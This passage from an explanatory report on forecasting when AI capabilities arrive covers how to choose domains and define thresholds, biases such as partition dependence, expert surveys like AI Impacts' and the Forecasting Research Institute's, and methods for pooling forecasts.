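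Forecasters may be able to answer this question before robots can do plumbing. If AI research keeps accelerating and the lags for robots and expert-judged work shrink in proportion, fixed delays matter little. But if those lags stay the same number of years while software and maths speed up, something other than research is limiting progress in robotics and expert-judged work. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified work, and an equivalent measurement for open-ended work would be the first direct evidence there.

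## How should domains and arrival be defined?

Forecasters should choose domains that suit the decision the forecast will inform, settle the list before asking anyone for probabilities, and define arrival precisely enough that two people judging independently would agree on whether a system had met the threshold. Each of these choices can move a forecast by years, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

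### Four ways to divide the field

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, compare three ways to divide AI's abilities: by cognitive ability, by practical skill, and by the tasks people use AI for. A fourth way, drawn from the history of driverless cars, is by operating conditions.

| Division | Number of categories | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | About 10 to 20 | Whether a good test score carries over to real work |
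| Practical skills | 232 work activities or about 14,000 skills, depending on the catalogue | The overall picture, or whatever a shorter list omits |
| Tasks as actually used | No fixed number | Tasks that AI can't do yet |
| Operating conditions | No fixed number | Combinations of conditions |

Psychologists have well-established lists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge, that are short enough to fit on a page. But an AI system that passes a memory test may not be able to do the jobs that require a good memory, and Morris and colleagues note that the link between cognitive abilities and job performance needs research. A list based on human psychology may also leave out abilities that only machines have.

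Practical skills such as coding and writing are easier to connect to a job, but catalogues of them are long. The US Department of Labor lists 232 work activities, and the European Commission lists about 14,000 skills. An expert giving probabilities at five dates for every skill on the European list would have to provide about 70,000 answers. A shorter list is manageable, but whoever shortens it often has no clear principle for deciding what to drop. The catalogues also go out of date as AI changes the jobs they describe.

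Records of what people use AI for appeal to policymakers because they reflect real demand. But they lag behind what AI can do, and they contain little about the tasks AI still fails at, whose arrival forecasters most need to predict.

Dividing a domain by operating conditions suits work that is much the same everywhere but harder in some circumstances. Conditions combine, however, so three types of road, day and night, and dry, wet and snowy weather make 18 combinations. A company whose cars drive on dry freeways and snowy streets has not shown that they can drive on a snowy freeway. Radiology can be divided by conditions too. The student who wants to be a radiologist could ask for one date for scans of adults on a familiar machine, and another for scans of children or scans from a machine new to the software.

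### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, giving governments an official list to work from. The indicators divide AI and robotics into nine domains and rate each from level 1, for problems solved long ago, to level 5, for systems that match every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

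OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3 as of November 2024. It rates social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence at level 2.

The OECD chose abilities over tasks because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and most of them need several abilities. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* reports that a core group of 30 specialists developed the ability scales, using expert judgement where no good tests existed. *The OECD AI exposure measure* links these abilities to jobs by comparing AI's ratings with what each occupation requires. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work.

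The ratings look even largely because of how the OECD built the scales. It put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what was still hard for AI at the upper ones, so most domains were bound to be rated near the middle. Level 3 in vision also may not be as close to human performance as level 3 in language, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

The nine ratings don't describe any single system either. The creativity rating of 3 was based on systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. A job that needs level 3 in both creativity and language might therefore have been beyond every system at the time. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026 but appears not to have published new ratings, so the existing ones are now two years old.

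### Splitting a category changes the forecast

The list of domains affects the arrival share even if every probability stays the same. In the invented example, the chances of arrival by the end of 2031 were 80% for accounts, 50% for scans and 10% for plumbing, which gave an expected share of 47%. If someone replaces accounts with bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns, each at 80%, the expected share rises to (80 + 80 + 80 + 50 + 10) / 5, or 60%, even though AI has made no progress. Fixed weights prevent this. If the three new domains split the one-third weight that accounts had, the expected share stays at 47%.

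Splitting a category can also change the probabilities themselves. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is *support*, the strength of the evidence a person sees for a description. Splitting A into named parts tends to raise its support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more prominent.

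Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more illnesses named, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three added illnesses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. The first group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the second gave it 16%.

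Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting dates. In it, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart-attack patient: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. A survey could easily have the same problem if it asked separate groups about separate periods for the arrival of an AI capability. When one group of medical students estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay and another the probability that the patient would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found totals both above and below 100% for two-way splits.

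### The pull towards equal shares

People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a question lists. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen named this *partition dependence* in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

Even specialists' forecasts can depend on how the possible outcomes are divided. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, describe an experiment in which two groups of Decision Analysis Society members forecast the society's size in five years by assigning probabilities to five ranges. One group had a single range for more than 1,000 members and gave it a median probability of 12%. The other group had four ranges above 1,000, which together received 27%.

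A simple formula gives a rough idea of how strong the pull is:

judged probability = λ · (k / n) + (1 − λ) · b

Here k is the number of listed options the event covers, n is the total number listed, b is the estimate the person would give without the bias, and λ is the strength of the bias. For the society, k/n was 20% in one group and 80% in the other. The two medians fit if λ is 0.25 and b is about 9%, which is lower than either group's median. This fit is approximate because the groups contained different people.

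The pull toward equal shares is stronger when people know less. Business students forecast two stock indices using four ranges, with "4,000 or below" covering either one range or three. For Jakarta's index, which they knew nothing about, the median probabilities for "4,000 or below" were 25% and 75%. These match the equal shares exactly, so λ was 1. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%, so λ was 0.5.

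Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that robots will be able to do home plumbing by the end of 2040, and that λ is 0.25. She will report 57.5% if four of the five date ranges on the form end by 2040, but 42.5% if only one does. The choice of date ranges therefore moves her median from before the end of 2040 to after it.

This pull towards equal shares applies when the probabilities of the answers must add up to 100%, as with date ranges or which trade robots will learn first. AI could become able to do both accounts and plumbing by 2040, so listing the two together need not have this effect.

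The wording of a question can suggest how many outcomes are possible without listing them. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that students gave a median probability of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15% when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two outcomes, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. They mostly found the same effects, though weaker, but one of the judgement questions and a test of people's choices gave no consistent support for them.

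Splitting a category affects forecasts most when each part gets its own answer. Fox and Clemen found that naming several business schools within a single option did not raise its probability, but listing the schools as separate options did. The Stanford doctors also saw the extra illnesses as separate options, so their answers fit both explanations. Giving a few examples in a domain's description is therefore probably safer than asking a separate question about each one.

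To reduce these biases, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting broad categories and comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. A question that names three ways robots might learn plumbing should also name three things that could stop them. Survey designers can also give two groups different date ranges and, if their answers disagree, use the formula above to make a rough correction. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) starts from a similar model to try to reduce the bias. Yes-or-no questions about a single date can be biased too, because they may pull people towards 50%.

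### What a threshold has to specify

A usable threshold has at least six parts. The table fills them in for one of the invented domains, preparing a small firm's annual accounts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task sample | 200 firms, chosen at random, with the records their accountants received |
| Human comparison group | Qualified accountants with five years' experience and their usual software |
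| Success rate | 95% of accounts free of errors that change profit or tax, and no worse than the accountants |
| Cost | At most half the accountants' median fee, including failed attempts |
| Permitted help | Any software, and answers from the firm's owner, but no other person |
| Judges | Three auditors who don't know which accounts came from AI |

Without a *task sample*, a stunt can meet the threshold. In 1984 a publisher released a book of prose by the computer program Racter, so if the threshold is "AI writes a published book", the capability arrived more than forty years ago. The sample also has to stay comparable over time. If testers draw it from jobs that firms still pay people to do, the easy jobs will drop out as AI takes them over, and AI's success rate may hardly rise even as it improves. Keeping the same tasks solves this, but the testers then have to keep them secret so that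 developers can't train on them.

The *human comparison group* can be ordinary adults or experts. Few ordinary adults can prepare a firm's accounts, so outperforming them at that task would mean little. The tools people are allowed to use also matter. Morris and colleagues' method compares a model with unaided people, but they point out that in practice both the model and the people would have calculators and search engines.

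*Cost* has to include failed attempts and checking. If an attempt costs $20 and a person's check costs $30, a system that succeeds half the time costs $100 per usable set of accounts. Brooks and his critics disagree about *permitted help* when they argue over whether a taxi with remote staff is driverless. The choice of *judges* matters most where no computer can check the answer. Judges should not know whether they are grading a person or a machine.

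The *success rate* probably deserves the most care, because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, then

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The table shows how much later AI would reach a stricter success threshold on the same task if the error rate per step halved every year.

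| Required success rate | Highest error rate per step | Delay after the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69% | None |
| 90% | 0.11% | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6.1 years |

Real systems can do better than the formula predicts. A system that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes would raise its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

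Verifying a strict success rate also takes a large test. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds more than 90% of the time, testers need 29 successes in a row. To show the same for 99%, they need 299.

### First arrival or still in service?

Forecasters also have to decide whether a withdrawal, such as Waymo's from freeways, should reverse the answer, as it does under an in-service rule.

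First arrival is the right choice when withdrawing an AI system would not undo its effects. If a system can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, taking it off the market doesn't recover the copies or instructions that people already have. First arrival is also better for studying technical progress, because a regulator's order or a company's bankruptcy doesn't erase a demonstrated ability.

An in-service rule suits people who will depend on the capability. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to employ in 2032 needs to know whether the software will be available that year. Its probability is

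P(in service at t) = F_d(t) × P(in service at t, given arrival by t)

If the software has a 90% chance of arriving by 2032, and an 80% chance of still being available then if it has arrived, the hospital should plan on a 72% chance that it will be available that year. Unlike the curve for first arrival, this probability can fall over time. The rule should also count any system that does the job, because developers often retire one model when they release a better one.

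First arrival has its own weakness, because a system can pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 18 successes on 20 tasks. A system whose true success rate is 85%, below the intended 90%, has about a 40% chance of passing. If ten such systems take independent tests, at least one will almost certainly pass. Requiring a second pass on new tasks makes a false arrival much less likely. Another option is to require twelve months of unbroken service, and by that rule Waymo's public freeway driving has not yet arrived.

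### A question written out in full

This question is about robots that handle objects. It uses the OECD's manipulation scale, on which AI was at level 2 in November 2024.

> What is the probability that AI will have reached level 3 or higher on the OECD's Manipulation scale by December 31 of 2027, 2030 and 2035? Level 3 means that robots consistently and reliably handle objects of varying shape, size and weight in moderately cluttered, changing surroundings. The answer will come from the OECD's published table of AI capability levels. Each rating counts from the date of the state of the art that the OECD assessed, not from the date of publication. The first rating of level 3 or higher counts as arrival, and a later downgrade does not reverse it. If the OECD has assessed no state of the art from the twelve months before a deadline, or has changed its description of level 3, three robotics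 researchers will decide by majority, using the 2025 description. The forecasters will agree on the three researchers before giving any probabilities.

This question has an advantage because the OECD has already written the scale and intends to keep rating AI on it. It matters whether the question refers to the date a rating describes or the date it is published, because the OECD published its November 2024 ratings seven months later.

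Several points could still be disputed. The OECD doesn't give a success rate for "consistently and reliably", and by the arithmetic above, requiring 99% instead of 90% could delay the arrival date by more than three years. It also doesn't specify a cost, or whether a remote operator may help when the robot gets stuck. One of its chapters requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, while the other says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. A strict panel could use the second wording to reject a system that qualifies under the first.

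Level 3 may already have arrived, since the existing rating is two years old. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41% on one set of two-armed robot tasks, which is well short of reliable, but a specialised robot system might do better. A purpose-built test like the one for accounts would settle most of these points, but somebody would have to pay for it every year until a robot passed.

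## How should experts be asked?

Experts should answer about domains they know, give a range of dates and a chance that the capability never arrives, and see where their answers conflict before anyone relies on those answers. The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, different groups read different descriptions of nearly the same event, and their median forecasts were 69 years apart.

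### Dates for 39 tasks

The research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It appears not to have published the 2024 results, which its *FAQ* described as "coming soon" in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey. The 2023 answers are now three years old, so they are more useful for studying how to ask experts than for learning what researchers currently expect.

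*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, of whom about 15% responded. It paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people worried about AI. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI earlier, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

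The survey covered 39 tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment website and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a real one by a particular artist. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Each respondent gave dates for four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. On average, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

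AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. This makes the answers to each one representative of the whole group, but a specialist in language models might have to say when robots will fold laundry. Another part of the survey used respondents' expertise by asking how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone thinks her area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at that pace. The median of these projections was 19 years. That is probably too long by the respondents' own account, because 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half.

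Between 2022 and 2023, experts' forecast dates for individual tasks moved much less than their dates for AI in general. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the median moved earlier by one year on average, while the medians for the two general milestones moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. The tasks were expected sooner, so their dates had less room to move, but it is also easier to hold a stable opinion about a specific task, such as laundry, than about everything people do.

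### Two milestones, 69 years apart

One general milestone, *high-level machine intelligence*, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, *full automation of labour*, arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude tasks or jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

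| Year by which the average forecast reached 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap has the wrong sign. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. At any date t, the probabilities should therefore satisfy

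P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t)

The survey's forecasts do the opposite. The people who answered about tasks and those who answered about occupations came from the same random draw, so a difference in their general optimism can't explain the gap. The questions themselves must have caused most of it.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This seems too small a difference to explain much of the gap, since even a war or pandemic that was certain to delay AI by ten years would account for only a seventh of it.

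The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the question about full automation, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could do, and give a date for it, so they came to the general question with a very hard case in mind. This is probably a better explanation, because machines can do every occupation only once they can do the last one, and people may forget that last one unless asked about it.

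The words may also suggest different things. "Task" can sound like a short piece of work with clear instructions, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities and often physical work. "Full automation of labour" might make people imagine an economy without workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. A survey could test these explanations by asking the same people about both milestones in random order and leaving out the question about the last occupation for half of them.

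Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and ruled out one more explanation for the gap, the statistical analysis, because the gap already appears in the raw answers. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations.

Adamczewski treats the two milestones as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that readers will remember only one number anyway, and that this is currently the earlier one. He found seven academic articles that quoted either milestone, and six gave only the date for tasks. His combined date is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, but few respondents may believe it. He found that forecasts of full automation by 2080 or 2100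 include one large group near 0% and another near 100%. He acknowledges that one could say experts have no stable opinion on the matter.

### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

The survey also asked every question about dates in two forms. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave years. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), they wrote the number of years until a "small chance (10%)", an "even chance (50%)" and a "high chance (90%)". The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities. Each person saw only one form throughout. The table shows the median answers from 2023 reported by Adamczewski.

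| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People who answered with years thought machines had an even chance of doing every task within 20 years. People who answered with probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30%, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Averaged together, the forecasts given as years reach an even chance after 17 years, and those given as probabilities after 34. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

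It isn't clear which form is closer to what people believe. The years printed on a form may suggest to respondents which dates are reasonable, as the choice of date ranges does in partition dependence. Until this is resolved, a survey should give each form to a random half of its respondents and publish both results. Surveys can still show how opinion is changing, even if the forecast dates themselves are unreliable. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022, so opinion did shift toward earlier dates.

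### From three answers to a curve

Three answers don't say what a person expects in the years between them. To fill these in, Grace and colleagues fit a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers and then average the curves. Its probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θᵏ) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

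Someone who gave the median answers for all tasks would put the probability at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. It also gives 24% within ten years, which this person never stated, whereas people who had to give a probability for ten years gave a median of 10%.

The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses. He replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three answers, but this barely changed the average, which is reassuring for a survey with hundreds of forecasts per question. A survey with only eight specialists in each domain should use the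 flexible curves, because one bad fit would have much more influence on the average.

A more serious fault for long-range questions is that a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the belief that a capability may never arrive. Some respondents seem to have wanted to answer "never". The mean answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70, so at least a few people entered enormous numbers. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a capability never arrives also can't honestly name a year by which it has a 90% chance of arriving, because they think the probability never exceeds 80%.

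The 2116 date for full automation is especially fragile for this reason. It is 93 years after the survey, but people who gave probabilities for fixed years went no further than 50 years ahead, where their median was 10%. The rest of their forecast comes from the curve. According to Adamczewski, the average curve for all occupations under the original method doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

### Asking the same people again

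The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions every month to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, instead of drawing a new sample each time. Members of the public and *superforecasters*, generalists with exceptional records of forecasting accuracy, also answer. The project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is due to run for three years.

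A standing panel makes it easier to tell when people have changed their minds, because the same people answer each time. In a survey that draws a fresh sample, the average might change only because different people answered. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

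Many of the panel's questions concern one domain. Early ones covered the driverless share of ride-hailing trips, the share of working hours in which people use AI, and hard mathematics, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Questions like these ask how high a number will be on a given date, and a forecaster can turn the answers into arrival dates. If S(t) is the best score any system has achieved by date t, and b is the threshold, then

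P(T ≤ t) = P(S(t) ≥ b)

One question about a score can therefore cover several thresholds. A share of taxi trips can fall as well as rise, so it suits an in-service rule better than a first-arrival rule.

A score is only useful if the test stays the same. The panel's median expert expected the best result on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The experts had evidently expected much slower progress, but the problems change over time, so a later model could score lower without being any worse.

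The choice of respondents matters too. The panel also forecast when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, so their earlier date here does not mean that they are generally more optimistic about AI or better informed. A survey should include both superforecasters and AI experts and publish their answers separately.

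### What the median of 2050 means

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's best-known result, a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, and the institute published the results in June.

The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards of human performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher standard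 than the 90th percentile, so anyone who quotes the date should use the full definition.

The definition leaves out plumbing and other manual work, so the date isn't comparable with the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence, which includes every task. It resembles the date of a last arrival, because a single office occupation that is hard to automate would delay it.

Both medians also depend on a condition. The institute first asked for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. It then asked for the date, supposing that this happened. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To remove the condition, multiply by 0.8:

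| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of two separate questions, and no single expert may have given both answers. Still, summarizing the forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes it sound about seven years earlier than it is.

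The panel was forecasting whether more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than whether it would exist. Relying on the members' agreement provides a way to settle the question, which is necessary because nobody has a test that covers every office occupation. But it also adds uncertainty about how the members will judge the system. An expert who is sure that a system will meet the definition by 2045 might give a later date if she expects her colleagues to be slow to admit it.

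### Questions that begin with "if"

Conditional questions show how one development would change a forecast of another. METR (2025) tried them with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report adds that estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%.

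Such answers can be checked against each other. For any two events A and B,

P(B) = P(A) · P(B if A) + P(not A) · P(B if not A)

If A is AI that beats researchers on month-long projects and B is the great speed-up, then 8% must be at least P(A) × 18%, so the superforecasters can give A at most about a 44% probability. If one of them thought A was 70% likely, at least one of the three answers would have to change. With so few participants, the exact figures matter less than the method's ability to reveal such conflicts.

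### A procedure for an uneven field

A survey of many domains could combine these methods in six steps:

1. Give each respondent four domains, three that match their work and one at random. The random one shows whether specialists answer differently from other people.
2. For each domain, ask for the probability that the capability never arrives, with "never" defined as not before 2100. Then ask for the years by which it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, supposing that it does arrive.
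3. On a later page, ask for the overall probability of arrival by one fixed year. This uses the other question form and allows for "never".
4. For each pair of domains, ask how likely it is that one will arrive before the other. Four domains make six pairs.
5. For one or two pairs that matter to a decision, ask a conditional question, such as "If A arrives by 2028, when does B?" Then ask the same question for the case where A has not arrived by 2028.
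6. Show respondents where their answers conflict, without suggesting which one is wrong, and let them revise. Keep the original answers as well.

This comes to about 30 answers per person. Asking everyone about everything would be impossible, because 20 domains make 190 pairs.

Respondents should see any contradictions between their own answers before they see anyone else's forecasts. Seeing the group's results can push people to conform, as may have happened in Underwood's survey of driving experts. Respondents who see only their own contradictions can revise their answers without that pressure.

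METR's pilot supports conditional questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has used "before 2100" together with three dates. The questions about which domain comes first, and the revisions, are suggestions that still need to be tested. People may make their answers consistent by changing whichever number is easiest to change, which would make the forecast tidier but no more accurate.

### One respondent's answers

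Suppose an engineer once built accounting software and now works on medical imaging. In December 2026 she answers questions about two of the invented domains, accounts and scans. All dates refer to the end of the year.

| Question | Accounts | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of never arriving | 0% | 20% |
| 25% chance, if it arrives | 2027 | 2030 |
| 50% chance, if it arrives | 2028 | 2033 |
| 75% chance, if it arrives | 2031 | 2040 |

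She gave her dates for scans assuming that the capability arrives at some point, so the program multiplies their probabilities by 0.8. This gives the capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 40% by 2033 and 60% by 2040.

A few pages later in the survey, she puts the overall chance that machines will be able to read scans by 2030 at 10%. The program shows her both figures. She decides she named 2030 too quickly because it is a round number, keeps the 10%, and moves her first date for scans to 2031.

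The conditional questions expose another conflict. If accounts arrive by 2028, she gives scans a 70% chance by 2033, and if accounts don't arrive by then, 30%. She thinks accounts have a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so her overall chance for scans by 2033 should be

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

But her dates gave 40%. When she sees this, she realises she answered the conditional questions as if scans were bound to arrive eventually. She thinks "never" is equally likely in both cases, so she multiplies both answers by 0.8, which gives 56% and 24%, an average of 40%.

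Finally, she gives an 85% chance that accounts will arrive before scans. Her other forecasts give accounts a 75% chance of arriving by 2031 and scans a 20% chance, so the chance that accounts come first must be at least 75 − 20 = 55% and could be as high as 100%. Her answer of 85% therefore adds information about how the two dates are related.

Her conditional answers imply a 28% chance (50% × 56%) that machines will be able to prepare a small firm's accounts by 2028 and read scans reliably by 2033. If she thought the two were unrelated, it would be 20%. A hospital could also use her answers to update its plans before anyone has built a reliable scan reader. If machines still can't prepare the accounts at the end of 2028, her chance for scans by 2033 falls from 40% to 24%.

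## How do many domain forecasts combine into one answer?

Getting one answer from many forecasts takes two operations. *Pooling* combines several forecasters' probabilities for the same domain. Combining domains uses the probabilities for each domain to forecast a milestone, such as the date by which AI can do everything on a list. A simple average is usually a good way to pool, but averaging across domains doesn't give the chance that every capability has arrived. That chance depends heavily on how correlated the domains are, and it can also change with the order of the two operations.

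### Three ways to average two experts

The *linear pool* averages the experts' probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w₁ · F₁(t) + w₂ · F₂(t) + …

The weights w add up to 1, and with equal weights this is an ordinary average.

A second method averages *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the pooled probability is the p that satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ · log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ · log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

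Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that averaging log-odds gives very low and very high probabilities more influence than the linear pool does. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 1% and another says 10%, so the linear pool gives 5.5% and the average of log-odds gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, while the average of log-odds falls to 1.0%.

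The third method averages *quantiles*, which means averaging dates instead of probabilities. If one expert's curve reaches 25% in 2027 and another's reaches it in 2035, the pooled curve reaches 25% in 2031.

The three methods can give very different answers when experts disagree. Suppose expert A's median arrival date for some capability is the end of 2028 and expert B's is the end of 2040. Both forecasts are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of one year for A and two years for B.

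| Arrival by the end of | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Average of log-odds | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 98% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 2032 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2034 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 2038 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 2040 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The linear pool keeps both opinions, with one peak around 2028 and another around 2040. It gives only about a 1% chance of arrival between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. Its median is 2032, but that date means little because the cumulative curve is almost flat there.

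The average of quantiles has a single peak at 2034, a date that neither expert expects. It gives a 90% chance that the capability will arrive within two and a half years of the end of 2034. Expert B gives that period about 4%, and expert A gives it almost nothing. Averaging log-odds produces an even stranger forecast, with more than 90% of the probability in 2032 and 2033, which both experts consider nearly impossible. This happens because the method gives heavy weight to probabilities near zero, and expert A has nearly ruled out a later arrival while expert B has nearly ruled out an earlier one.

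The log-odds result also depends on how the question is divided. The table's figures come from applying the method to the chance of arrival by each date. Applying it instead to the chance of arrival in each short period, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, moves the median from the end of 2032 to the spring of 2031.

The methods also give different results for capabilities that may never arrive. If expert A gives "never" a 0% chance and expert B gives it 20%, the linear pool gives 10%. Averaging log-odds gives 0%, because a single forecast of 0% overrides all the others. Averaging quantiles gives 20%, because the top fifth of expert B's quantiles are "never", and averaging any date with "never" gives "never". Only the linear pool gives a sensible compromise, which matters for any survey that allows "never" as an answer.

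### Which average performs best?

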